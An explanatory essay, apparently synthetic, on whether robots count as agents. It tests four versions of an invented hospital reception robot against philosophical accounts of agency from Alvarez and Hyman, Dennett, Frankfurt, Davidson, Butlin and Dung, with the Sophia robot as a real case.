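# Agency as a multidimensional concept, and whether it gives clear answers about robots

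## What does it mean to ask whether a robot is an agent?

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely move or be moved. Philosophers have long disagreed about why people have this capacity and a stone rolling downhill does not, and robots add difficult new cases. A robot can now answer a question or show someone to a room, but it is not obvious whether the robot is acting or whether something is only happening in it.

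A visitor asks the robot at a hospital reception desk, "Where is the pharmacy?" and the robot replies, "Second floor, on the left." This invented example has four versions, meant for comparison.

In the *recorded robot*, a simple program checks incoming speech for keywords, and the word "pharmacy" triggers a stored sentence. In the *operated robot*, a hospital employee in a back room replaces this program, listening through the robot's microphone and typing the words it speaks. In the *language-model robot*, a language model composes a new reply. This robot stays in place and does nothing until someone speaks to it. The *errand robot* runs on the same model but also has a memory, wheels and a standing instruction to help. It approaches visitors, checks that the pharmacy is open, gives the reply and leads them there.

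The visitor can't tell from the reply alone which robot is at the desk, but other situations would reveal differences. If the pharmacy had moved to the ground floor last week, the recorded robot would still send people upstairs. The employee behind the operated robot would presumably know about the move. The language-model robot would give the right answer only if someone had updated its information, while the errand robot might discover the move when it checked.

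Such variations help, but they cannot settle the matter either. The operated robot would probably do best on all of them, but the credit would belong to the person in the back room, who is plainly an agent. The robot in the lobby does little more than relay that person's decisions, as a telephone relays speech. So we need to consider what produces a system's behaviour as well as how it behaves across many situations. One of the four panels at a May 2026 symposium held by the Canadian AI research consortium IVADO addressed this problem. According to the conference report, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), neither of the panel's two speakers thought that suitable behaviour was enough to make a system an agent.

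### A real case: Sophia

A similar confusion has already arisen in public over Sophia, a talking humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted Sophia citizenship, becoming the first country to do so for a robot, as Korosec (2017) reported in *Saudi Arabia’s Newest Citizen Is a Robot*. Television appearances and conference speeches made Sophia famous and started an argument about who or what was doing the talking.

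According to Hanson Robotics' web page *Sophia*, the robot's replies sometimes come from software alone and sometimes from a team of writers, with a person helping to steer. The company calls the result "hybrid human-AI intelligence". In its answers to common questions, it adds that prepared speeches combine scripted dialogue with AI under a technician's control, but that most of Sophia's conversations are autonomous. These are the manufacturer's claims, and some are plainly promotional (in the same answers, the company credits Sophia with learning empathy and compassion).

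According to Business Insider, the AI researcher Yann LeCun suggested that people call the robot Sophia "Wizard-of-Oz AI", after the showman behind the curtain. Ben Goertzel, one of the scientists behind Sophia, replied that he had never pretended it was close to human-level intelligence. He described it as human-looking hardware that ran different programs on different occasions.

If Goertzel is right, the question "Is Sophia an agent?" is badly formed unless it specifies the occasion. Sophia resembles the recorded robot when it runs a loaded script, and is closer to the operated robot when a person chooses its lines. An audience has no good way to tell which is happening.

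The philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that robots and humans have different kinds of agency, opens a book on human-robot interaction with the controversies about Sophia. In *Humans and Robots*, a review of that book, Durt (2022) complains that Nyholm leaves the relation between robots and AI vague and skips borderline cases such as certain chatbots. This complaint is also relevant to the language-model robot at the reception desk, which is close to being a chatbot in a plastic casing.

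### How a language model runs a robot

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or word fragment in a sequence. It produces a reply by making one prediction, adding it to the text and predicting again. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe most current AI systems as still essentially prediction machines of this kind, though with some capacity to generalise to new uses.

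In the language-model robot, speech-recognition software turns the visitor's question into text. The model continues that text with an answer, ideally using a floor plan that the hospital has included in its input, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. The errand robot's model can produce a command instead of a spoken sentence, such as one to look up the pharmacy's opening hours or drive to the lift. Other software carries out the command and returns the result to the model as more text, so the model's next prediction depends on what happened.

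A more direct route is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and words into movement commands. Chai and Railton list this type among the models that can serve as the core of an AI agent. Most real robots work less smoothly than the errand robot. Chai and Railton caution that robots and other embodied agents remain largely in research and early deployment, and that perception, navigation and handling objects are still difficult.

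Their paper contrasts early versions of ChatGPT, which only reacted to prompts, with later systems that take steps of their own. When someone asks for a cinema ticket, such a system looks up showtimes and reviews without further prompting, considers the person's known tastes and buys the ticket. The language-model robot and the errand robot differ in much the same way, though they run on the same model. If the errand robot has more agency, the additional agency must come from what surrounds the model: the memory, the wheels, the standing instruction and the loop that returns results. It is therefore safer to ask whether the whole robot is an agent than to ask this about the model inside it.

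### Agent, agency and action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and "agency" as the exercise of that capacity. Using "agency" to mean the capacity itself is more convenient for comparing robots. A robot on standby at night then keeps whatever agency it has during the day, just as a sleeping receptionist does. An action is what an agent does when it exercises the capacity to act.

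The remaining question is what counts as doing something. Ludwig Wittgenstein posed the classic version when he asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that a common reading contrasts raising one's arm with an arm that goes up because someone tickles the sleeper. The arm moves in both cases, but only the first is an action. We can likewise ask what remains of the reception robot's *answering* if we subtract the sounds from the loudspeaker. When someone in the back room operates the robot, something clearly remains, but it belongs to the operator rather than the robot.

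The word "act" also has looser and stricter uses. A fire acts on a log when it burns it. Ants building a nest act in a stricter sense that excludes the fire, and a long tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle distinguishes both from intentional human actions, such as making a phone call or knitting a sweater. In the loosest sense, anything that causes a change is an agent. All four robots qualify because their loudspeakers move the air, but a slamming door also qualifies, and nobody who argued about Sophia meant agency in this sense. In the strictest sense, only beings capable of intentional action are agents. The serious disagreement is over where to draw the line between these two extremes, and rival theories of agency use different tests to draw it.

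### Four things that are not agency

Agency is most likely to be confused with consciousness, which here means having experiences such as sights, sounds, pains and pleasures. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, but still call them agents. At the IVADO symposium, Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, likewise argued that the forms of agency that matter for governance and safety often do not require consciousness. Facal reports that another speaker, Patricia Gautrin, illustrated the opposing view with the philosopher David Chalmers's "zombie", an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. If agency requires experience, the zombie is not an agent, and neither are very sophisticated machines. That requirement has to be argued for, and even if it holds, whether a robot is conscious and whether it acts are different questions.

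Either intelligence or agency can exist without much of the other. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, which is a hard problem, but Chai and Railton note that people do not typically consider such systems agents, because they only predict and categorise. A sponge larva has no more than a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan. But it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, which on their view gives it a modest claim to agency. They also think that intelligence and agency tend to grow together, since acting is a way of learning. Even so, a language-model robot's ability to explain a prescription in six languages would not mean that it ever started anything on its own.

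A *moral agent* is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible. This requires much more than agency. A cat that stalks a bird is acting, but it would be a mistake to blame it for cruelty. A *moral patient* is a being that matters morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is the usual example, because people owe it a great deal even though it can do very little. The errand robot might be an agent even if it isn't to blame for a wrong direction and switching it off doesn't wrong it.

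The philosopher Jeff Sebo told the symposium that a minimal kind of agency, with goal-directed behaviour and some adaptive independence, may be enough to describe a wide range of living things. He thinks moral status and responsibility are more closely tied to richer kinds, which add beliefs, desires and intentions, or the ability to revise these in response to reasons. Knowing that a robot has some kind of agency is therefore little help in deciding how to treat it unless we also know which kind.

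### The engineer's agent and the lawyer's agent

Computer scientists use the word "agent" much more freely. A well-known AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, the parts that produce its output. Franklin and Graesser compared ten definitions from researchers and companies in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) and found no general agreement. They objected that the textbook definition makes every program an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting.

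Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses and acts on that environment over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not meet this definition, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A thermostat does, since it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accept this result and remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes.

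All four reception robots are agents on the textbook definition, since each has a microphone and a loudspeaker. The errand robot is also clearly an agent on the stricter definition, because driving down the corridor changes what its sensors pick up. The recorded robot is a doubtful case because, although it runs all day, its sentence is hardly a means to anything it will later detect. Neither definition settles the philosophical question, and Russell and Norvig did not intend theirs to. They offered the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, "not an absolute characterization that divides the world into agents and non-agents".

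Lawyers and economists use the word "agent" differently, for someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, as an estate agent does for a seller. Franklin and Graesser point out that whoever acts in place of another must act, so this use of the word presupposes the ordinary one. If they are right, calling a robot the hospital's agent cannot show that it acts, because the label already assumes that it does. The hospital is the principal of all four robots in the sense that they operate on its authority. That is not enough to show that they act, since the signs in the corridor are also there on the hospital's authority and do not act.

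These uses are easily confused when a company advertises an "AI agent". Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, contrasted two of them at the symposium. He said computer scientists typically mean a system that performs goal-directed tasks using tools, reasoning and current information. Philosophers also require self-directedness, the pursuit of ends that are the agent's own. Present systems get their goals from outside. An engineer and a philosopher could agree on every fact about the errand robot and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they use the word differently.

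Some disagreements about agency are about more than vocabulary. Facal reports that Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models are agents in any meaningful sense, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. That is a claim about what the models are like, and new evidence could count for or against it. On the same panel, Dominic Martin proposed a broad conception of agency that requires only some representation of the world, some goals or preferences, and the ability to act on both. He suspected that the threshold for agency is lower than people tend to assume.

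Chai and Railton propose seven capacities for agency rather than look for a canonical definition. These are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Each is a matter of degree, so a system has a profile of levels. Such a profile might replace a yes-or-no answer about whether a robot is an agent, or it might only postpone one.

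### Two questions about the four robots

With these other meanings set aside, we can ask whether the concept of agency gives a yes or no answer for each version of the robot. The recorded robot does not seem to be an agent. In the operated version, the employee seems to be an agent but the machine does not. Informed people disagree about the language-model robot and the errand robot, and it is not clear in advance whether they lack some fact about the machines or whether the concept does not settle these cases.

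The other question is whether anything practical depends on the answer. A visitor who follows the robot's directions is trusting something, and someone may be responsible if the directions are wrong. Cossette-Lefebvre warned that calling AI systems agents can create confusion about responsibility, trust and moral standing. Sebo and Martin would both start with such concerns and ask which capacities are relevant to them, rather than first settling whether a machine is "really" an agent.

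Doubt about agency can also do harm. Alexis Morin-Martel, who researches trust and technology, described to the symposium what he calls agentic distrust, the suspicion that whoever one is talking to may not be an agent. As Facal summarises his worry, people who feel this distrust may start to manage or ignore others as if they were objects, and some of those others will be human. For example, a visitor who mistakes the operated robot for an autonomous machine and snaps at it is being rude to the employee controlling it from the back room.

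## What do theories with a single test of agency say about robots?

The most direct way to decide whether the four robots are agents is to apply a test. A *threshold account* of agency has one test, or one fixed set of tests, that divides agents from everything else. Philosophers have proposed many such accounts, with tests ranging from one so easy that acid passes it to one so hard that a cat may fail it. The employee who controls the operated robot passes every test, so for that robot, this section considers only whether the machine in the lobby is an agent.

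### Anything that makes things happen

In *Agents and their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) describe an agent as something or someone that makes things happen. To make something happen is to exercise a power to cause an event of that kind. By this definition, oxygen is an agent when it rusts iron, and so is acid when it dissolves zinc.

Ordinary speech gives this view some support, since we talk about cleaning agents and say that beavers build dams, but it could be loose. The philosopher Richard Taylor held that only self-moving beings, such as animals and people, are agents, and that lifeless matter only undergoes change. He pointed out that it never makes sense to say that it is up to the acid whether it dissolves the zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that acid can't choose whether to use its power, not that it lacks the power or doesn't use it. The man who drops the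 zinc into the acid can choose, and for a reason, but on their view that makes him a special kind of agent rather than the only genuine kind.

Some philosophers think causal interactions are symmetrical, so that the acid and the zinc simply react with each other. If they were right, we couldn't tell which of the two was acting, even on this very generous account. *In Defense of the Agent and Patient Distinction* opposes them with cases from chemistry and molecular biology in which the interaction is asymmetrical, with an agent that acts and a "patient" that undergoes the change.

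All four robots pass, as they do in the loosest everyday sense of "agent". Alvarez and Hyman raise a complication about parts and wholes in human bodies. When a woman raises her arm, events in her brain make the arm rise, but they doubt that she, rather than parts of her body, causes those events. They are unsure where her own agency begins and suspect that the boundary is vague. We can similarly ask whether the robot speaks or only its loudspeaker does. The answer matters little here, since the loudspeaker would be an agent too. The account is of little use at the reception desk because it counts even a loudspeaker as an agent.

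### Treating the robot as if it had goals

Daniel Dennett's test is whether we can successfully predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he calls taking the *intentional stance*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett does not separate whether something has such mental states from whether it is an agent, so the same test settles both. This view is attractive because we already use the strategy with people and animals, whose inner workings we can seldom inspect.

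Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses a version of this test for the most basic part of its five-dimensional account of agency. A pocket calculator fails the test because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining, so we gain nothing by supposing that it wants to get its sums right. A chess program passes, since an opponent can sometimes predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to capture the queen. Dung argues that this doesn't make agency depend on who is watching, because the patterns in the behaviour are objective even though we need the intentional stance to pick them out.

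Suppose a visitor tells the recorded robot, "I've just been to the pharmacy. Where are the toilets?" If we treat the robot as wanting to help, we expect directions to the toilets. If we know the keyword rule, we expect "Second floor, on the left", and we are right. The recorded robot fails the test because a one-line rule predicts its answers better than the intentional stance does.

We have no such rule for the language-model robot. The best way to predict its reply to a new question is to ask what a helpful and well-informed receptionist would say, so it passes. There is some disagreement about its goal. Dung thinks we can best predict large language models by crediting them with the goal of predicting text accurately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead holds that a goal-directed system must prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. A model that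 has only learned to match human writing has no such preferences, but later training on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers typically gives it some. A model in a hospital lobby would normally have had this training, so the disagreement makes little difference here. The errand robot passes more easily still, because we can also predict where it will go.

The operated robot is a difficult case for Dennett because the intentional stance can show that there is an agent somewhere without showing where it is. Treating the voice in the lobby as a rational agent works better than it does for any of the other robots, but the rational agent is in the back room. If someone cut the cable, the machine would fall silent. The machine alone therefore fails Dennett's test, but we had to decide what counted as the system before we could say so.

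*Discovering Agents* offers a related test that doesn't depend on what an observer finds useful. Roughly, agents are systems that would change how they choose actions if those actions affected the world differently. If, after building work, "Second floor, on the left" sent people into a storeroom, the recorded robot would keep saying it. The language-model robot would change its answer only if someone updated its information or complained to it. The errand robot would arrive at the storeroom with the visitor and could try another route.

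### States that represent and states that motivate

Christian List and Philip Pettit wanted an account of agency that could cover groups such as companies, which seem to act but have no brains of their own. They therefore looked for the functions that any agent must perform, whatever it is made of. Laukyte (2017) applies their account to machines in *Artificial agents among us*.

On this account, an agent needs states that represent how its environment is, states that motivate it by specifying how the environment should be, and a capacity to process both and act on them to close the gap between the two. List and Pettit also require some rationality, meaning that an agent's representations and motivations must fit its environment, one another and its actions. Laukyte gives the example of a thermostat that registers 15°C when someone has set it to 25°C. It makes sense for the thermostat to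 turn up the heating, but if it is in working order and cools the room to 10°C instead, we can't regard it as a rational agent.

Laukyte requires only that we can describe a system's behaviour as if it followed from reasoning, which brings her account close to Dennett's. She does not think that the thermostat wants anything. Others would require the system to have real internal states that represent the world and motivate its behaviour.

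The recorded robot fails on either reading. Its stored sentence may happen to be true, but it doesn't track the pharmacy's location, and nothing in the program functions as a goal. A thermostat passes on Laukyte's reading, so it is a better candidate for agency than a robot that answers questions in English. The operated robot also fails, because the relevant states belong to the employee.

The errand robot meets the conditions well. It registers that the visitor is at the desk, its standing instruction implies that she should be at the pharmacy, and it keeps going until she is. The language-model robot probably meets them too, but only barely. The floor plan in its input can represent the building, and its training has given it something like a motive to help. Its reply narrows the gap between what the visitor knows and what she needs to know. But the robot never checks whether she understood,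 so the gap may stay open without affecting what it does next.

### Living by one's own norms

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed an account of "minimal agency" in 2009 that requires no mental representations at all. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live*, sets out its three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system is a distinct individual.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its own activity in relation to its environment, rather than something that the environment merely pushes around.
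- *Normativity*: the system regulates its activity according to norms, so that the activity can succeed or fail.

Tomczyk asks how a bacterium swimming towards glucose differs from a hurricane or a candle flame. All three hold together for a while and exchange energy with their surroundings, but we would not call the hurricane or the flame an agent. Unlike them, the bacterium can improve its situation. It has to keep producing itself or it will fall apart, so some changes are good for it and others bad. Enactivists such as Barandiaran and his colleagues, who explain minds through the activity of organisms in their environments, hold that an agent's norms come from the agent itself.

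All four robots do poorly by this standard. The recorded robot and the language-model robot only respond, and the operated robot's activity comes from someone else. The errand robot approaches people unprompted, which gives it some interactional asymmetry, but the hospital supplies its norms. If it led every visitor to the wrong room, it would fail by the hospital's standards, but nothing would have gone badly for the robot itself.

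The errand robot doesn't need to act in order to go on existing, even if driving to its charger looks like self-maintenance. With a flat battery, it sits undamaged in the corridor until someone plugs it in, whereas a starved bacterium disintegrates. Tomczyk does not think that an agent must be biologically alive. She suggests that an artificial agent is possible, but that it would work so much like an organism that we could not tell the two apart by how they function. A robot with wheels and a language model is not nearly that similar to an organism.

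In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) read the same conditions more loosely. They take normativity to mean that goals or objectives guide a system's behaviour. They add ideas from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders and arrive at four conditions: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. In their view, AI systems based on large models meet all four more fully than other kinds of AI do, although the users set the goals. The language-model robot and the errand robot would both pass.

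Whether two of the robots count as agents therefore depends on how one word in the definition is read. The stricter reading seems closer to the original aim, which was to distinguish agents from other things by what they are, without relying on an observer's or designer's purposes. The looser reading may be more useful to a company comparing products, which is what Wissuchek and Zschech wanted it for.

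The strict account also shows that we can't simply rank these theories from easy to hard. It requires less mental sophistication than List and Pettit's account, since a bacterium can meet it, but it is harder for machines to meet, and the most capable robot in the hospital fails it.

### Guiding one's own movements

In 1978 Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on what is going on during it, and that philosophers had been wrong to focus on what happened before it. On his account, someone is acting when they guide the movement, which means they are ready to correct it if something pushes it off course. A driver who lets a car coast downhill may be happy with its speed and direction and do nothing at all. She is still driving, because she would brake or steer if she needed to.

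Frankfurt applied this test to animals as well as people. A spider walking across a table is guiding its legs. If a boy moves its legs in the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them, the spider isn't walking. The spider can pass the test without reflecting or having a reason it could state.

The operated robot is like Frankfurt's spider on strings, with the employee in place of the boy who pulls them. No one controls the recorded robot, but it doesn't guide its own behavior either. If a passing trolley drowns out the words "second floor", the recording keeps playing. The errand robot corrects its movements as Frankfurt's test requires. It steers around the trolley, waits when the visitor falls behind and then returns to its route.

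The language-model robot is harder to classify. Each word it produces depends on the words before it, so there is some steering while it composes the sentence. But once the sentence reaches the loudspeaker, the robot doesn't notice the trolley. If the visitor says "Sorry?", it will repeat the directions, but that is a response to a new prompt. It is doubtful whether this amounts to guiding its speech.

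Frankfurt also required that the agent do the guiding, not just a mechanism inside it. We don't adjust our own pupils to the light, for example, because a mechanism in us does it. A critic could object that the errand robot contains nothing but mechanisms, though one could say much the same of the spider. It is more useful to compare different processes within the robot. The fan that speeds up when the processor gets hot is like a pupil. Steering around the trolley is much more like walking, because it serves the errand that the whole robot is on. If the spider passes Frankfurt's test, it's hard to see why the errand robot shouldn't.

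### Acting for reasons

The most influential accounts of agency in modern philosophy set a standard that a spider cannot meet. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intentionally turns on a light and so unknowingly alerts a burglar. Both descriptions refer to a single event. Since that event was intentional under the description "turning on the light", alerting the burglar is also something the person did.

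On this view, acting intentionally means acting for a reason. We can state the reason as a short piece of practical reasoning that connects a goal to a way of reaching it. The employee's goal is for the visitor to find the pharmacy, and telling her "second floor" is a way to achieve it. Davidson, unlike Anscombe, also required that a desire for the goal and a belief about how to reach it cause the action.

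The desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way. Imagine the employee wants to play a trick by sending someone to the wrong floor. The thought makes him so nervous that his finger slips and he types the wrong number. His desire and belief caused the mistake, but he did not make it on purpose. Philosophers have found it very hard to say what "the right way" is without assuming what they are trying to explain.

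Davidson's theory is appealing partly because it requires no mysterious extra ingredient in action, only causes of a particular kind. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) describes a criticism of this feature, the "disappearing agent" objection, which says that when we look closely at an action we find a cluster of causes and effects and no agent among them. The objection matters for robots because it applies to people as well. If a person can be an agent while being a cluster of causes, we need some further reason to deny that a machine can be one.

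The recorded robot and the machine in the operated version fail the test because neither has beliefs or desires. The employee's typing is intentional under the description "telling a visitor the way". If the loud reply wakes a baby, waking the baby is also something the employee did, as in the case of alerting the burglar.

Whether the other two robots are agents depends on whether they have beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most supporters of the standard theory are realists about these. They think that a system has a belief only if it contains the right kind of internal state, even if we can predict its behavior well by pretending that it has beliefs. It can be difficult to tell whether it does. Kim Sterelny has argued that we can sometimes explain an animal's behavior just as well by simpler drives as by desires. We might likewise explain the errand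 robot's behavior by a simpler drive instead of a desire to help.

Davidson's requirements for belief were especially strict. As Tomczyk explains, he thought that only a creature with language could have beliefs, because believing something requires understanding truth and falsity. An agent in his sense exchanges meanings with other people and knows what would make its sentences true. Davidson concluded that only humans qualify as agents.

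His argument looks different now that machines can talk. A cat still fails his test, even though it clearly seems to want food. A robot that runs on a language model can at least handle sentences, so we have to ask whether it understands what would make them true. At the IVADO symposium, Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, which is one answer to this question. People who disagree with her would have to argue that the robot does understand what would make its sentences true.

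### Can a machine already act for reasons?

Patrick Butlin thinks that some machines do act for reasons. He has in mind systems that learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries out actions and receives numerical rewards that shape what it does later. In the *model-based* form, the system also uses a model of what its actions will lead to. Dung reports the argument, which Butlin published in 2023. We can set it out like this:

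1. A model-based system represents which states are likely to follow from which actions.
2. It represents how valuable those states are.
3. It uses both kinds of information to select an action.
4. To represent facts that count in favour of an action, given one's goals, and to act on the basis of those facts, is to act for a reason.
5. So a model-based system acts for reasons.

Suppose an errand robot of this kind has to choose between two lifts. The east lift is closer, but porters often hold it for patients' beds. The robot represents where each lift will probably take it and how long the trip will take, gives a higher value to arriving sooner, and picks the west lift. The fact that the west lift is quicker counts in favour of taking it, and the robot takes it because it represents that fact.

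A simpler reinforcement-learning system could choose the same lift out of habit. It would have learned that taking the west lift tends to be rewarded, without representing what the lift leads to. We could tell the two robots apart by making the outcome worthless. If the pharmacy closed for the afternoon, the model-based robot could stop taking people there as soon as it registered the closure. The habitual robot would carry on until enough wasted trips had weakened the habit. Psychologists run this kind of experiment on animals to find out whether an animal is pursuing an outcome or repeating what has worked before.

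The first three premises describe how engineers build certain systems, and they are not very controversial. The argument depends on these premises, not on the word "agent". *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that reinforcement-learning researchers call their trained systems "agents" by convention, and recommends the neutral word "policy" instead. Because the label is a convention, we can't learn anything about agency from it.

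*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) had already defended the label on other grounds. It compared reinforcement learning with *supervised learning*, in which a system learns from examples with the correct answers attached. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is all that the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency require. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to whether an output is useful for getting something else later, so Butlin counted only reinforcement-learning systems as agents. This claim is weaker than the claim that some reinforcement-learning systems act for reasons.

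Dung accepts the description of these systems but denies that what they do amounts to acting for reasons. He calls it *goal-directed control*. In his view, a reason for action must be the system's own, and a calculation can steer behaviour without belonging to anyone in this way. When you reach for a cup, your brain may calculate where different hand movements would end up. You can't inspect these calculations or call them to mind, and they are not your reason for reaching, which is that you wanted some tea. If the fourth premise were true, your motor system might count as acting for reasons too.

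Dung suggests that for an agent's reasons to be its own, it would be enough for the agent to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there is an easier way. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* gives a more modest account of the awareness that comes with acting for a reason. We don't need to have our reasons at the front of our minds, but we feel that what we are doing is reasonable and know that we could explain ourselves if we had to. The lift-choosing robot has nothing like this awareness if all it does is compare expected values. Adding a language model could enable it to produce an explanation, but we would still want to know whether the explanation had anything to do with the choice.

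The example of the motor system shows that the fourth premise is too generous as it stands, but it may not defeat Butlin's conclusion. In the case of the cup, we can contrast the hidden calculations with the person's own reason, which was the tea. A model-based system may have no higher level to contrast with its calculation, since the calculation is how the whole system decides what to do.

Requiring people to endorse their reasons could also exclude too many actions. David Velleman argued that people sometimes disown the desires that move them, and that Davidson's theory therefore leaves the agent out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele replied that such people still take part in what they do, though defectively. A smoker who gives in to a craving she hates still lights the cigarette. If Mele is right, reflective endorsement may be a feature of better actions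 rather than a requirement for every action.

The argument seems to establish that some machines, unlike thermostats or creatures of pure habit, choose actions by their expected results, but it does not establish that they act for reasons in the sense Anscombe and Davidson had in mind. Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding.

This doesn't settle whether the two robots with language models are agents. Language models are usually trained with reinforcement learning on people's ratings of their answers, but that doesn't guarantee that they represent the results of their actions and weigh them up. To find out whether the errand robot does, we would have to look inside it, or close the pharmacy and see how it responds.

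### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each account to the four robots. Minimal agency appears twice because its two readings give different results.

| Account of agency | Recorded robot | Operated robot (machine only) | Language-model robot | Errand robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to cause change: Alvarez and Hyman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional stance: Dennett | No | No | Yes | Yes |
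| Representing, motivating and acting: List and Pettit | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Minimal agency, with norms of the system's own | No | No | No | No |
| Minimal agency, with goals from any source | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance of movement: Frankfurt | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Belief and desire as causes: Davidson | No | No | No for Davidson, others disagree | No for Davidson, others disagree |
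| Choosing by expected results: Butlin | No | No | Depends on its workings | Depends on its workings |

Most of these verdicts are fairly clear. The recorded robot and the operated machine pass only the test that acid also passes. The errand robot is clearly an agent under several theories and clearly not one under another, and hardly any of this disagreement is about what the robot can do.

### One concept or several?

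These philosophers may be talking about different things. We can check by replacing the word "agency" with a separate name for each test, such as "causal power", "self-maintenance" or "acting for reasons". If a disagreement disappears when we do this, it was about what the word means.

Some of the disagreements disappear. Alvarez and Hyman agree with Davidson that acid dissolves zinc and that it has no reasons for doing so. They reject his view that actions are events, but this doesn't affect any of the verdicts on the robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Davidson's theory needn't cover all agency. If we treat it as an account of one especially important kind, it is compatible with the minimal agency of bacteria.

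The history of the word also suggests that the theories were about different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Anscombe's main work on action did not contain the word "agency". Davidson used it occasionally, always assuming that agency is essentially intentional action. It would be odd to fault a theory of intentional action for not covering bacteria.

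But the various kinds of agency have more in common than a name. Each theory is meant to distinguish what something does from what merely happens to it, based on something about the thing itself. Taylor denied that anything is up to acid. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, similarly wants AI researchers to reserve "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". People who share this concern can disagree about which things are agents and still be discussing the same question.

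Giving "agency" several meanings also won't settle some disagreements, because they aren't about the word. Dennett and the realists disagree about whether there is more to having a belief than behaving in a way that the intentional stance can predict. Butlin and Dung disagree about what it takes to act for a reason.

Much of the table's conflict over the errand robot is therefore only apparent. The robot makes things happen, pursues a goal that the hospital gave it and guides its own movements, but it doesn't keep itself in existence as a bacterium does, and these claims are compatible. There is still real disagreement about whether it also believes anything or has reasons of its own for going to the second floor.

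## How do multidimensional accounts describe a robot's agency?

We could record each of the errand robot's abilities separately instead of combining them into one verdict. A *multidimensional account* does this by dividing agency into components that come in degrees and can vary separately. A system's levels on all the components make up its *agency profile*.

Dung developed a multidimensional account with artificial systems in mind, published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. Several of its five dimensions correspond to rival theories of agency. For instance, passing Dennett's test is the lowest level of one dimension, and acting for reasons is another dimension. Dung thinks people use the concept of agency for so many purposes that no single theory can serve them all.

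### Five dimensions

*Goal-directedness* means seeking or maintaining certain states across many situations and despite disturbances. A system reaches the minimal level if it passes Dennett's test, as a chess engine does and a pocket calculator doesn't. A bacterium also passes, because it reliably avoids harmful substances. The high level requires goal-directed control, which means choosing actions by the value of their expected results, so a creature that acts purely from habit has goals only in the minimal sense.

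A system has *autonomy* to the extent that it functions without anyone deliberately intervening. A minimally autonomous system starts its own behaviour. Animals do this, as do programs that keep video-game characters active without prompts, but a television stays off until someone turns it on. A highly autonomous system can have some innate knowledge, but it must rely more on learning and be able to develop behaviour and goals that its designer never intended. Cats count as highly autonomous because their behaviour isn't stereotyped and they acquire new preferences over their lives.

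*Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world in pursuit of a goal without going through someone else. A program has none if it only presents information and a person decides what to do with it. It has low efficacy if it controls something while a person supervises, corrects and helps. A video-game program also has low efficacy, because it acts only in a virtual world. High efficacy requires acting directly and successfully on the physical world, with no human help or monitoring. Animals have high efficacy, and Dung thinks robots might too.

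The *planning* dimension covers decisions that depend on one another over time, and predictions that reach far ahead. The minimal level is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, that is, treating something as worth having because it helps to get something else later. Dung's animal example is scrub jays. Reinforcement-learning systems also qualify, because their training favours the greatest total reward over the greatest immediate one. The errand robot would be planning in this sense if it checked the opening hours before every trip because it had learned that this prevents wasted trips, but not if it were just following a programmer's rule. Above the minimal level, plans become longer and more coherent, with no fixed point that counts as high. Dung expects such plans to go with general intelligence.

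*Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons. Dung thinks a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons. To decide what has beliefs, he adopts conditions that Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak proposed for animals. The system must be able to combine a piece of information with others and use it for different goals. The information must have some structure, typically parts that represent things such as objects and properties, and the system must revise it when it gets new evidence. A robot would not meet these conditions if it could use the pharmacy's location to answer "Where is the pharmacy?" but not to tell a wheelchair user that she needs the lift. Humans act for reasons, and Dung thinks intelligent animals perhaps do too.

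### Why goals come first and consciousness stays out

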